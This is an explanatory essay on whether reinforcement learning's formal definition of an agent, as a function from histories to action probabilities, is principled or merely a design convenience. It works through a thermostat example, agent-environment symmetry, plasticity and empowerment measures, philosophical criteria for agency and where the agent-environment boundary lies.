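# Is reinforcement learning's definition of an agent principled or merely practical?

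## The agent in reinforcement learning, and two uses of its definition

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error how to maximize its total reward, a numerical signal. Researchers have used it to train programs that play backgammon and Go, to move robot arms and, more recently, to tune language models that operate a phone. In this field, the agent is the system that learns and decides, and the environment is everything it interacts with. The field formally defines an agent by the signals it can receive, the signals it can send, something that turns the first into the second and, usually, a reward.

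This definition is very useful to people who build agents, but it is less clear how well it describes agents in general. A person, a bacterium and a company all take in information and act, yet nobody listed their possible observations beforehand. So the definition may capture something about what agents are, or it may just be a convenient way for an engineer to set up a problem. Deciding between these means examining the definition's parts one at a time, which requires the formalism.

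### Once round the loop

The standard account is *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (second edition, 2018). Time is divided into discrete steps. At each step, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a reward, a single number, and a new state. The steps can vary in real-time length, and the states and actions can be almost anything. Sutton and Barto's examples of actions range from setting the voltage on a robot's motor to deciding whether to go to graduate school.

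A thermostat will do as a running example. It is about the smallest thing that anyone puts in the class: Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides based on another standard textbook, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots. This thermostat has two observations, cold and warm, and two actions, heat and off. Heating always leaves the room warm at the next step. With the heater off, a cold room stays cold and a warm room stays warm three times out of four. The reward is 1 if the room is warm at the next step, less a cost of 0.7 if the heater was on. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

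| Room now | Action | Room next | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | heat | warm | 1 | 0.3 |
| cold | off | cold | 1 | 0 |
| warm | heat | warm | 1 | 0.3 |
| warm | off | warm | 3/4 | 1 |
| warm | off | cold | 1/4 | 0 |

With a discount rate added, the table is a complete Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world, so whoever defines the state has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If the walls of the room stored heat, for example,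 the state would have to record how long the heater had been running as well as whether the room was warm.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The ordinary thermostat's policy is to heat when cold and switch off when warm. To compare policies one needs the return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ at 0 only the next reward matters, and as γ approaches 1 the distant future weighs more and more. The value of a state under a policy is the return one can expect when starting there and following that policy. Values satisfy a recursive relation, the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. For the ordinary thermostat with γ = 0.5 this gives

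v(cold) = 0.3 + 0.5 v(warm)

v(warm) = 0.75 + 0.5 [0.75 v(warm) + 0.25 v(cold)]

and the solution is v(cold) = 1.0 and v(warm) = 1.4. A policy of constant heating is worth 0.6 from either state. Never heating is worth 1.2 from a warm room and nothing from a cold one. In this little world no policy beats the ordinary one, which makes it optimal.

So far the thermostat's reading and the state of the room have been the same, but an agent often sees less than the full state. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and an observation function that specifies what the agent sees in each state. *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments* (2021) illustrates this with a cup of tea. An agent that uses its hand observes "hot", "warm" or "cool", while one with a thermometer observes a temperature in degrees.

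Suppose the thermostat's sensor is wrong one time in ten. If the heater has just been on, the room is warm, so a reading of "cold" must be an error and it is better to leave the heater off. A rule that uses only the latest reading will switch it on. Good behaviour therefore depends on what the agent did earlier as well as on what it observes, which is a reason to define agents over whole histories.

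### The bare definition

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, give the definition in its barest form. They begin with an interface, a pair of countable sets (A, O) with at least two actions in A and at least one observation in O. A history is a finite sequence of actions and observations, a₀o₁a₁o₂ and so on, starting from the empty history in which nothing has happened yet. Write H for the set of all histories and Δ(X) for the set of probability distributions over X. Then

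an agent is a function λ: H → Δ(A), and

an environment is a function e: H × A → Δ(O).

An agent is anything that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given any possible past. An environment assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given the past and the action just taken. The two take turns, producing a stream of actions and observations that can go on forever.

The thermostat has two actions and two observations, so there are four possible action-observation pairs at each step and 4ᵗ histories of length t. After ten steps, that is more than a million histories, and an agent function has an entry for each. The ordinary thermostat fills this table using a simple rule, with "heat" wherever the last observation is cold and "off" wherever it is warm. Only the empty history needs a separate entry, which can be "off", because the agent in this version acts before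 it has observed anything.

The definition describes both the environment and the agent only by the probabilities of their outputs. It leaves out the environment's hidden workings, which can be anything, and the agent's memory, beliefs, learning algorithm and program. Abel and colleagues point out that their agent is exactly a history-based policy, and they see no real distinction between an agent and a policy. Even learning needs no separate component. A thermostat that starts switching on earlier after a week of frost is still following one fixed function of its history, which now includes that week.

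The idea goes back to *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a mid-1990s paper by Russell and Subramanian that introduced the term "agent function" for a mapping from sequences of percepts to actions. Their version is deterministic and takes only past percepts as input. They distinguish the function from the program that computes it. The definition is still used for analysis as well as engineering. For example, *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) starts from the same pair of sets and treats the agent as a channel that predicts actions from observations, and the environment as a channel that predicts observations from actions.

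Reward is also absent from this core. Abel and colleagues add it afterwards, as a function from an action and an observation to a number, based on the reward hypothesis (roughly, that maximising expected cumulative reward can express any goal). They leave open whether reward is a function inside the agent or a special number that arrives with each observation. For the thermostat, it takes four values: 1 for off and warm, 0 for off and cold, 0.3 for heat and warm, and −0.7 for heat and cold, a combination that this room never produces. Other authors include reward from the start. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter's theory of an ideal general agent, each input consists of an observation and a reward. So researchers mostly agree on the two sets and the two functions, but not on whether reward belongs with them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) go further in *Three Dogmas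 of Reinforcement Learning* and say that the field has no canonical model of an agent.

### Controllers and animals

The picture has two ancestors, and they pull in different directions.

The first is optimal control, a branch of engineering that developed in the 1950s. Its problem was to design a controller that minimises some measure of a system's behaviour over time, such as the fuel a machine burns or its distance from a target. Richard Bellman approached this problem using the ideas of state and value function, and in 1957 he introduced the MDP. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented reinforcement learning to a control conference as a direct approach to the same sort of problem when the transition probabilities are unknown. In a footnote in their chapter, Sutton and Barto explain that they use "agent", "environment" and "action" instead of the engineers' "controller", "plant" and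 "control signal" because more people understand them. In this tradition, an agent is a controller that someone has put in place.

The other source of reinforcement learning is the psychology of trial-and-error learning. In 1911 Edward Thorndike proposed that animals learn to repeat responses followed by satisfaction and to drop those followed by discomfort. He was describing animals that nobody had designed. The two lines of work stayed mostly separate until the late 1980s, when Chris Watkins combined learning from experience with the MDP in the way that is now standard.

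Artificial intelligence uses a looser definition. In the *Intelligent Agents* chapter of their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Their examples are eyes and hands for a human, cameras and motors for a robot, and keystrokes and network packets for software.

### Design use and recognition use

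In design use, a designer stipulates the parts of the definition. In their opening chapter, *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto say they take the perspective of a researcher or engineer who explores designs for machines. One of their examples is a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that produces a useful chemical. The actions might be target temperatures and stirring rates, the states might be sensor readings plus a list of ingredients, and the reward might be the rate at which the chemical appears. A designer can choose these badly, but can't be mistaken about them in the way one can be mistaken about a fact. Sutton and Barto call such choices "more art than science".

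Other accounts have the same starting point. In *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, the learner knows its possible states and actions from the start and has to discover how the world responds and what earns reward. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) explicitly describes the environment from the designer's perspective.

Two recent papers on language models show how much freedom this leaves. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) describes a model conversing with a user, where the user's possible messages are the observations and the model's possible messages are the actions. Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, build a system that operates a smartphone. Its observations are screenshots plus a task instruction. Its actions are clicks, drags and a few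 higher-level operations, such as opening an app, which they include to make training more efficient. A parser extracts the command for each action from the language model's text, and the rest of the text counts as internal reasoning. So the model's whole message is an action in the first set-up, while most of it counts as internal reasoning in the second. Both are reasonable design decisions, and more efficient training is a good reason to add an action.

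The other use of the definition is recognition, where the system already exists and an observer has to find the agent's parts in it. Sutton and Barto's opening chapter includes an example of such a system, a gazelle calf that struggles to its feet minutes after birth and is running half an hour later. Nobody specified the calf's action set, so its actions could be muscle contractions, steps or directions to run in. A person who takes the thermostat off the wall has the same problem on a smaller scale. Inside are a metal strip that bends as the air warms, an electrical contact and a wire to the boiler. The observation could be the temperature of the air, the bend in the strip or the state of the contact. An observer who doesn't have the design sheet to look up the answer has to argue for one.

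Two older sources let the viewer decide what counts as an agent. Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent a tool for analysing systems, and deny that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. They say one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 on receiving "2 + 2 =", though they doubt that anyone would learn much from it. For Russell and Subramanian, an agent is a physical entity "that we wish to view" in terms of perceptions and actions. The definition would be merely practical if the viewer's choice were entirely free, but a tool for analysis can fit some things better than others, so the choice may be less free than these remarks suggest. The definition's success in design is also not evidence that it works for recognising agents, because engineers can build excellent controllers by stipulating an interface, whether or not an animal such as a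 calf has one.

### What "principled" would require

The word "principled" has no settled meaning, and the textbooks do not apply it to their own definition of an agent. The three criteria below were chosen for this report and come from no source.

The first use is discrimination, which means the definition should separate agents from other things. The line need not be sharp, but a definition that a calculator, a rock and a gazelle all satisfy equally well fails to define an agent.

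Determinacy concerns a system already accepted as an agent. The definition and the facts about that system should together determine its boundary, what it observes, what it can do, and what its reward is. The thermostat shows how this can fail. With the other numbers unchanged, its policy is optimal for any heating cost between 0.25 and 1.6, so someone who watched it for years and assumed it was optimal could not work out that the heating cost is 0.7.

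Derivation is the most demanding standard. It requires the parts of a definition to follow from weaker assumptions. Expected utility theory is the usual example of success. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assumed only that a person's preferences between gambles obey four axioms, and proved that such a person ranks gambles as if by the expected value of some utility function. They derived the utility function, whereas reinforcement learning's definition of an agent assumes the sets A and O from the start.

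A definition is "merely practical" here if it serves design but meets none of the three yardsticks. That would not make it a bad definition, since a designer needs none of them. A definition can also meet one yardstick and fail another. Suppose every physical system had exactly one correct interface. Determinacy would then hold for the interface, but discrimination would fail completely, because the rock would have one too.

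## What the bare definition counts as an agent

An agent function only has to assign a probability to every action after every history. A rock on a hillside therefore counts as an agent if its observations are "sun" and "shade" and its actions are "stay" and "roll", because it stays with probability 1 after every history. A thermostat whose switch has stuck on "heat" also counts, as does one whose response to each history was chosen by throwing dice.

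Requiring the set of actions to have at least two members doesn't exclude anything, because the observer can list an action that the thing never takes. The rock meets the requirement because the observer listed rolling as one of its actions, though it never rolls.

This breadth is useful to a designer. If the penalty for heating the room were less than 0.25, the best policy would be to heat after every history, and a definition that excluded constant functions would exclude that policy. The breadth is a problem when the definition is used to recognize agents, where the rock is a standard puzzle. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) take up Daniel Dennett's question of what principle decides whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot has agency. They answer that whether a system has agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of prior choices about how to describe the system.

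Some textbooks openly define agents this broadly. *Agents*, a section of the first edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, defines an agent as something that acts in an environment, and its examples include a worm, a lamp, the wind and gravity. Whether an agent has preferences is, in their words, "a modeling assumption". The second edition's list, in *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, keeps the lamp but drops the wind and gravity and adds a corporation.

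### Swapping the agent and the environment

The wind is an awkward example of an agent because it is usually part of some other agent's environment, but the formalism does not rule it out. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* that agents and environments are the same kind of object. For the proof, let H_O be the set of histories that end in an observation and H_A the set of those that end in an action, with the empty history in both so that either side can go first. The agent is then λ: H_O → Δ(A) and the environment is e: H_A → Δ(O).

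If we rename every action an observation and every observation an action, the histories that ended in an action now end in an observation, so H_A becomes H_O, and Δ(O) becomes Δ(A). The function e still gives the same probabilities, but it now maps H_O to Δ(A), so it is an agent. The same renaming turns λ into an environment, and doing it twice restores the original. The swap needs at least two observations as well as two actions, since otherwise the new agent would have only one action. The 2025 paper requires this, while the 2023 definition allowed a single observation.

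In the thermostat example, the swap makes the room an agent that observes "heat" or "off" and chooses "warm" or "cold". After "heat", it always chooses "warm". After "off", it chooses "cold" if its last choice was "cold", and otherwise chooses "warm" three times out of four. This policy uses memory and chance, so it is more sophisticated than the thermostat's, which depends only on the latest reading.

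In some cases the symmetry gives the right answer. When Alice plays poker with Bob, each player's actions are the other's observations, and each is an agent in the other's environment. But the definition treats the room the same way it treats Bob, so it counts the room as an agent too.

### Measuring influence in both directions

Perhaps an agent is something that its observations influence and that influences them in turn. The same paper makes this precise with directed information, a quantity that James Massey introduced in 1990. Suppose someone who knows all the observations so far wants to predict the next one. Ask how many bits of uncertainty the agent's actions would remove, and add up the answers over all steps:

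I(A → O) = Σᵢ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

This is the agent's empowerment. Its plasticity is the same sum in the other direction. It measures how much the earlier observations help to predict the next action when the earlier actions are already known. Abel and colleagues generalise the sum to any windows of time, so they can measure plasticity partway through learning.

Agents have zero plasticity if their actions are constant, follow a fixed sequence, or depend only on how much time has passed. So the measure excludes the rock in the sun, the stuck thermostat and a clock. The paper speculates that an input-output system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero.

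The thermostat shows a difficulty with this. Here are the long-run averages for four versions of it in the room described earlier, in bits per step. (The arithmetic is for this example and does not come from the paper.)

| Thermostat | Plasticity | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| stuck on "heat" | 0 | 0 |
| flips a fair coin | 0 | 0.31 |
| ordinary | 0.65 | 0 |
| ordinary, but does the opposite one time in ten | 0.32 | 0.13 |

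Only the faulty thermostat passes. The ordinary one has no empowerment because its readings fully determine its actions, so anyone who knows the readings learns nothing more from the actions. The same is true of every deterministic agent. Since every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, an optimal controller can fail under the current definition even though a slightly faulty one passes. The paper derives a matching result for plasticity, which is zero for any agent in a deterministic environment, and suggests that measuring the effect of observations on an agent's memory or beliefs would avoid the problem.

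A natural fix is to measure potential influence, which the paper also allows. Empowerment can be the maximum over all agents that might occupy the thermostat's place, and plasticity the maximum over all environments it might face. The ordinary thermostat then passes and the stuck one still fails, as they should. The drawback is that empowerment no longer depends on the thermostat, since it is the same for anything wired to that room. Capdepuy, whose thesis the paper builds on, observed this about empowerment defined as a capacity.

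The repaired definition still treats agent and environment symmetrically. The paper proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals the environment's plasticity, because these are the same sums under different names. Their maxima are also equal, so the room meets the repaired definition whenever the thermostat does.

These two ways of comparing degrees, instead of applying a threshold, don't reliably identify the agents. The two numbers add up to the same total for both sides, so their sum can't distinguish agent from environment. Calling the more plastic side the agent would separate the ordinary thermostat from its room, but in the poker game it would count only the player with less influence as an agent and treat the other as environment.

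There is also a limit on having much of both. All the information that the actions and the observations share splits exactly into plasticity and empowerment. The shared information can't exceed the information in either sequence alone, so over a common stretch of n steps

plasticity + empowerment ≤ n log min(|A|, |O|).

The paper illustrates the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light flickers at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely. In the rooms between, the light is partly random and partly controlled by the lever. The limit applies only when learning and control are measured over the same stretch of time, so an agent can alternate between them. Still, being "more of an agent" can't simply mean having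 more of both.

Both measures also depend on the interface. If the rock's possible observations are "kicked" and "left alone", it has plasticity because it rolls when kicked. If rolling takes it out of reach of further kicks, its place in the world also carries some empowerment. Only the list of signals has changed. The two measures describe how signals pass across an interface, which is useful to know, but they don't identify which side is the agent.

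### The missing model of an agent

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel and colleagues, argues that the field has a standard model of an environment but no standard model of an agent narrower than the agent function. For environments, researchers can use the MDP, which describes a broad family of decision problems, or one of its close relatives. A researcher asked for a canonical model of an agent might name a popular algorithm such as Q-learning, which learns how much reward to expect from each action in each state, but that is only one way an agent could work. Abel and colleagues credit the point to Anna Harutyunyan's essay *What is an agent?* (2020), which says that the field lacks even a basic conceptual picture of an agent. As one practical result, they say, researchers struggle to define the difference between "model-based" and "model-free" agents precisely.

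λ is general and many papers use it, but that isn't enough to make it the canonical agent model. The environment function e is equally general, and nobody thinks e is what makes the MDP useful. The MDP's Markov condition excludes some environments, which makes it possible to prove that a deterministic optimal policy exists and to compute it. A canonical agent model would similarly have to exclude some agent functions and support theorems about the rest.

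Using the symmetry to swap agent and environment in a fully observed MDP gives a restricted class of agents, those whose next action depends only on their own last action and the latest observation. The theorem about optimal policies still holds, but it now describes the best way for someone else to steer such an agent. The complaint therefore seems right, because the swapped MDP is still a model of something to be controlled, not of a controller.

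Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, proposes a candidate for a canonical model of an agent. He believes the model is already widely held in psychology, artificial intelligence, economics, control theory and neuroscience, and it contains nothing specific to any organism or world. *Three Dogmas* supports the effort and notes that several recent proposals agree on many points, but still lists the choice of a canonical model as an open question. Agreement between disciplines would be evidence that a model is useful to them, which is weaker support than a derivation.

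### Agency as a product of learning

Philosophers have proposed other criteria for agency. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defends the field's habit of calling reinforcement learning systems agents, using a criterion that the rock fails. His criterion is meant to capture minimal agency, the most basic difference between agents and everything else.

Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's account, on which an output is an action if the system learned to produce it in response to some internal state, partly because that state goes along with some feature of the world. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this definition, but a thermostat doesn't, because its makers built the connection in. Butlin objects that the account is too broad. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories, learned to answer "panda" because certain internal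 patterns go along with pictures of pandas, so it meets every condition even though it doesn't pursue anything.

AlexNet is a product of supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct answer for each input and the answers have no effect on which inputs come next. Butlin compares it with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. DQN never finds out which move was correct. After each move it adjusts its estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s by a fraction of the error

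R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward just received and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state. If a move earns nothing but leads to a state from which points are available, its estimate rises, then so does the estimate for the move before it, and credit works its way backwards. DQN therefore comes to make moves because of what they make possible later. On Butlin's view an agent is a system that produces some of its outputs selectively because of a learning process, where that process is sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs and serves to promote some form of feedback over whole episodes.

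This criterion excludes glaciers, hearts, thermostats and AlexNet, and includes the bird and DQN. It also breaks the symmetry, since both poker players have learned in the required way and the room has learned nothing. A language model that has only learned to predict text doesn't meet the criterion, because its outputs never affected its inputs during training. The same network could meet it if trained on sequences in which its outputs affect what comes next and the whole sequence is evaluated.

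Some of its other implications are harder to accept. In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, and its choices don't change the options. Butlin denies that systems for these problems are generally agents, because they have no later states to steer towards. But a good bandit system will sometimes pick an option that looks worse in order to learn about it and choose better afterwards, which is acting for the sake of a later benefit. He also excludes planners, programs that receive a model of the environment from a programmer and work out the best policy, because they don't learn. So his account counts a DQN that engineers have frozen after training as an agent, even though it responds without planning, but excludes a program that plans ten moves ahead from rules someone gave it.

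A second network can be trained by supervised learning to copy what a trained DQN does in every state. The two then have the same agent function, but Butlin says that only the original is an agent, because agency depends on how a system came to have its dispositions. He accepts that, for the same reason, an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent. If he is right, no restriction on λ could separate agents from other systems, because λ doesn't include how a system came to have it. An observer who only watched the two networks play couldn't tell them apart either.

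There may be richer kinds of agency above this minimum. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which search forward through a model of their environment are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". R-Max, an algorithm he discusses in the earlier paper, does this kind of search. It learns from experience one table of where each action leads and another of the reward in each state, and before acting it calculates the total reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. What it expects to find on the left is recognisably its reason for turning left, but only in a limited sense, since a table of reward estimates is a minimal sort of reason.

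*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) is stricter and makes the ability to form counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions the essential property of any agent. On a natural reading, that would exclude DQN, which estimates how good an action is without predicting what will follow. But once R-Max has finished learning, one could record its choice in every state and replace it with a program that looks up those choices. The program would behave identically without modelling anything, so the agent function doesn't determine whether a system has this property either.

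### Whether to call a trained policy an agent

There is also a case for not calling a trained network an "agent" by default. Training produces a policy, which is a neutral term. The word "agent" suggests planning, goals and perhaps some awareness of one's situation. A trained network may have these, but that depends on how it computes its outputs, and the choice of training method doesn't settle it. The field's use of the word isn't evidence either, because Russell and Subramanian were writing about agent functions in the mid-1990s, well before there were large trained networks to examine.

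The bare definition gives this some support. Abel, Precup and colleagues define an agent as a history-based policy, but the two words aren't interchangeable when there are several agents. Ten robots running copies of one policy are ten agents with only one policy among them. A policy is a function, which has no location and does nothing until something runs it, so λ describes how an agent behaves without identifying the thing that behaves.

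The argument is also weaker against a system that is still learning, because such a system can adjust when its environment changes and keep pursuing reward, while a frozen policy may become useless. One could therefore call the learner an agent and the frozen system only a policy. Butlin rejects a view of this kind. He prefers to define actions by their causes, and the frozen system's outputs still have the right causes.

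Much of the disagreement is about how much calling a system an agent implies. DQN can be a minimal agent in Butlin's sense without planning, so his argument doesn't justify inferring planning from the label "agent". Reinforcement learning may well make planning more likely, since it rewards results over many steps without specifying how to achieve them. That is a reason to inspect a network for planning, but it doesn't show that the network plans.

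The real conflict between the two positions is over the mimic. Suppose it matches the original DQN in both behaviour and internal workings. Anyone predicting how the two networks will play an unfamiliar game should then treat them alike, and for prediction their histories are at most evidence of how they work. History does matter to whether a system is supposed to achieve anything. On Butlin's account, a DQN that loses has failed at a goal of its own, while a mimic that makes the same moves has at most failed to copy accurately.

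## Where the agent ends and the environment begins

Reinforcement learning usually draws the line between agent and environment further in than a robot's casing or an animal's skin. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto give the general rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. A robot's environment therefore includes its motors, joints and sensors, and a person's includes their muscles, skeleton and eyes. Sutton and Barto also place the calculation of reward outside the agent, even when it happens inside the body. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its environment works and still be unable to complete its task, just as a person can understand a Rubik's cube without being able to solve it.

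If this rule gave one answer for every existing system, the definition would meet the standard of determinacy for at least its boundary.

### Applying the rule

Suppose a thermostat contains a chip that reads a sensor and signals a relay, an electrically operated switch, to turn the boiler on or off. The chip can send either signal, but the relay may stick, so its position is not under the chip's absolute control. By the rule, the relay is outside the agent, and the action "heat" is the signal rather than the flame. *Agents and Environments*, in Poole and Mackworth's textbook, draws the same distinction with an agent that buys paper. The agent can issue a command to buy 12 rolls at $2.10, but the store may have run out or changed its price, so the purchase can differ from the command.

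This answer came easily because we started from the chip, but older thermostats don't have one. When the air cools, their metal strip bends and closes a contact, which lets current flow. No part can set another arbitrarily, so on a strict reading nothing is left inside the boundary. We could call the strip the agent, or the strip and the contact together, but the rule gives us no way to choose, because it only defines what lies outside an agent we have already picked out.

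The rule works better on a robot, because engineers have already separated the program from the machinery. The program can request any voltage within a range, but the arm's movement also depends on load, friction and wear. That suggests treating the voltage request as the action. But Sutton and Barto also describe robots with several agents operating at once, where one makes high-level decisions and another carries them out. Each agent has its own boundary, and the lower agent is part of the higher one's environment. Sutton and Barto say the boundary can be in different places for different purposes, and that in practice a designer fixes it by selecting the states, actions and rewards.

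An exercise in Sutton and Barto's textbook asks where the boundary lies for someone driving a car. The actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques at the tires, or choices of where to go. Sutton and Barto ask whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free, and leave the question to the reader. If their rule that an agent must have absolute control over its actions were applied strictly, it would exclude most of these options, since a driver on ice can't fully control where the car goes. It would also exclude "go to graduate school", one of their own examples of an action, because the school might reject the applicant. They evidently don't mean the rule that strictly, and it is better understood as advice to designers not to list something as an action if the agent can only attempt it.

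Control can also grow with practice. A learner driver has to think about the pedals to turn left, but an experienced driver doesn't. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent gains control and understanding. If so, even one agent with one purpose may not have a permanent boundary.

A program's own memory is harder to place. The thermostat with an unreliable sensor does better if it remembers whether the heater was on at the last step. If its chip stores this as a single bit, the chip can write either value, so the rule gives no reason to put the bit outside the agent. But the rule doesn't put it inside either, because it only states a condition for being outside, and the chip could write just as freely to a memory card across the room.

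If the bit is inside the agent, the agent has two observations and two actions, and its behavior depends on its history. If the bit is outside, each observation is a reading plus the stored bit, and each action is a heater setting plus a bit to write, so the agent has four of each. It can then behave the same way using only the latest observation. The wiring is identical in both descriptions. Sutton and Barto's framework permits both, since it allows a state to include memories and an action to be purely mental, such as directing attention.

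### Moving the boundary without changing the machine

The same machine can be described with the boundary between agent and environment in different places. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the choice often makes no difference to what a learning algorithm does, but does affect much of the theory about it.

His first example is a program that learns to play Atari games, as DQN does. The game produces a high-resolution image, and the program shrinks it before passing it to a neural network. The agent observes the full image if we count the shrinking as part of the agent, and the small one if we count it as part of the environment. The network receives the same numbers either way. But Q\*, the function that gives the best achievable return after each observation and action, will generally differ, because two full images with different best achievable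 returns may shrink to the same small one. So it is unclear which Q\* the program is supposed to learn.

Jiang then gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. A learner faces context A or B with equal probability. Its only action earns 1 in A and 0 in B, and the only prediction it can represent is a reward of 0.5 in both contexts. The same situation can be described as a single context in which the action earns 1 or 0 at random. The learner can't distinguish A from B, so it behaves identically under both descriptions and earns 0.5 on average.

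A standard type of theorem guarantees that a learner's average reward v will satisfy

v ≥ v\* − 2√(C(ε + ε′)).

Here v\* is the best possible average reward, C measures how well the data cover the available actions, ε is the error from imperfect fitting, and ε′ is the mean squared gap between the true expected rewards and the closest function the learner can represent. In this example C is 1, ε is 0 and v\* is 0.5.

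If the problem is described with one context, the true expected reward is 0.5, so ε′ is 0 and the theorem guarantees 0.5. If the same problem is described with two contexts, the true rewards are 1 and 0. The prediction is off by 0.5 in each, so ε′ is 0.25 and the guarantee falls to 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is useless because no reward is below zero.

The value functions, the optimal policy and its value, and the Bellman error (how far a function is from satisfying the Bellman equation) all depend on the boundary between agent and environment. The average return of a fixed policy from the usual starting conditions does not depend on it, because anyone can measure that return by running the policy many times and averaging the results.

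The thermostat shows how even optimality can depend on the boundary. Suppose a computer simulates the room and uses a random-number generator to decide when a warm room cools. Jiang's "boundary 0" includes the generator in the environment's state, so everything after the start is predetermined. An optimal policy for that boundary can predict the next cooling and heat only when it needs to. With the earlier numbers, its expected value from a warm room is 1.65, compared with 1.4 for the best policy that observes only the room. From a cold room, the values are 1.125 and 1.0. (These calculations are not Jiang's.) The ordinary thermostat's expected value from a warm room is 1.4 under both boundaries. It is optimal when the boundary lets a policy observe only the room, but not under boundary 0, so an observer who calls a system optimal needs to say which boundary they mean.

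The difference has practical consequences when a program learns by imitation. Jiang describes a task that ends in one of two states, each requiring a different final action to earn the full reward. An expert who can see which state it has reached always succeeds, whatever it did earlier. A learner that can't tell the states apart has to use its earlier actions to improve its odds, but it may learn nothing about how to do that from the expert's demonstrations, because the expert's policy is optimal for a different boundary between agent and environment.

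### A guarantee that does not depend on the boundary

Jiang removes the dependence for Fitted Q-Iteration, an algorithm that learns from a fixed set of recorded steps. Each record consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. The algorithm starts with any function from a class F. At each round it picks the function f in F with the smallest average squared difference between f(s, a) and

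r + γ max f₀(s′, a′),

where f₀ is the function from the round before and the maximum is over next actions a′. The states enter this calculation only through the numbers that the functions assign to them. Those numbers are the same wherever one draws the boundary, so the algorithm itself is boundary-invariant.

The usual analysis assumes that updating any function in F with the Bellman equation gives another function in F. That update takes an average separately for each state and action, so it depends on what counts as a state. Jiang instead requires that for every f in F there is a g in F with the right overall average,

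E[g(s, a)] = E[r + γ max f(s′, a′)],

for every distribution of states and actions that the relevant policies can produce. He also requires a condition on squared errors that ensures regression can find g. He then proves that some function f\* in F is unchanged by this kind of update, and uses it in place of Q\*. After k rounds, the resulting policy earns at least as much as the policy based on f\*, minus

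2/(1 − γ) × [√(Cε)/(1 − γ) + γᵏVₘₐₓ],

where Vₘₐₓ is the largest possible return. The first term shrinks as the fitting improves and the second shrinks with more rounds. In the two-context example, the prediction of 0.5 has the right average under both descriptions, so Jiang's matching analysis for that simpler setting guarantees 0.5 under both.

The new guarantee compares the learner with f\*, a standard that depends on which functions the learner can represent, rather than with the best possible policy. Jiang doesn't want to abandon the older analyses, because their stronger assumptions make the mathematics easier. His result covers only boundary changes that leave the learner's functions and data unchanged, so it doesn't apply to the driver, whose possible actions change from one description to the next.

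More data will not necessarily reveal the right boundary. Suppose an observer records many contexts, never the same one twice, and the reward is 1 about half the time. The reward could be random, or each context could determine it completely. Jiang proves that, for any finite sample, there can be so many contexts that no method will tell these two cases apart meaningfully better than guessing. The observer would have to return to the same context and see whether the reward changed. But "the same" could mean the same image on the screen or the same contents of the computer's memory, including its random-number generator, and choosing between these already means choosing a boundary.

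### Memory held in the environment

A person who folds down the corner of a page doesn't have to remember the page number. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce the term "artifact" for an observation that guarantees a different observation occurred earlier. A folded page guarantees that the reader once saw it unfolded. The paper proves that one can drop at least one observation from a history containing an artifact without losing information about the next observation.

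They also define externalizing memory. Roughly, an agent does this if it performs better in an environment with artifacts than any agent of the same design, with the same or less capacity, can perform in a copy of that environment without the artifacts. Capacity here means the number of parameters the agent can learn.

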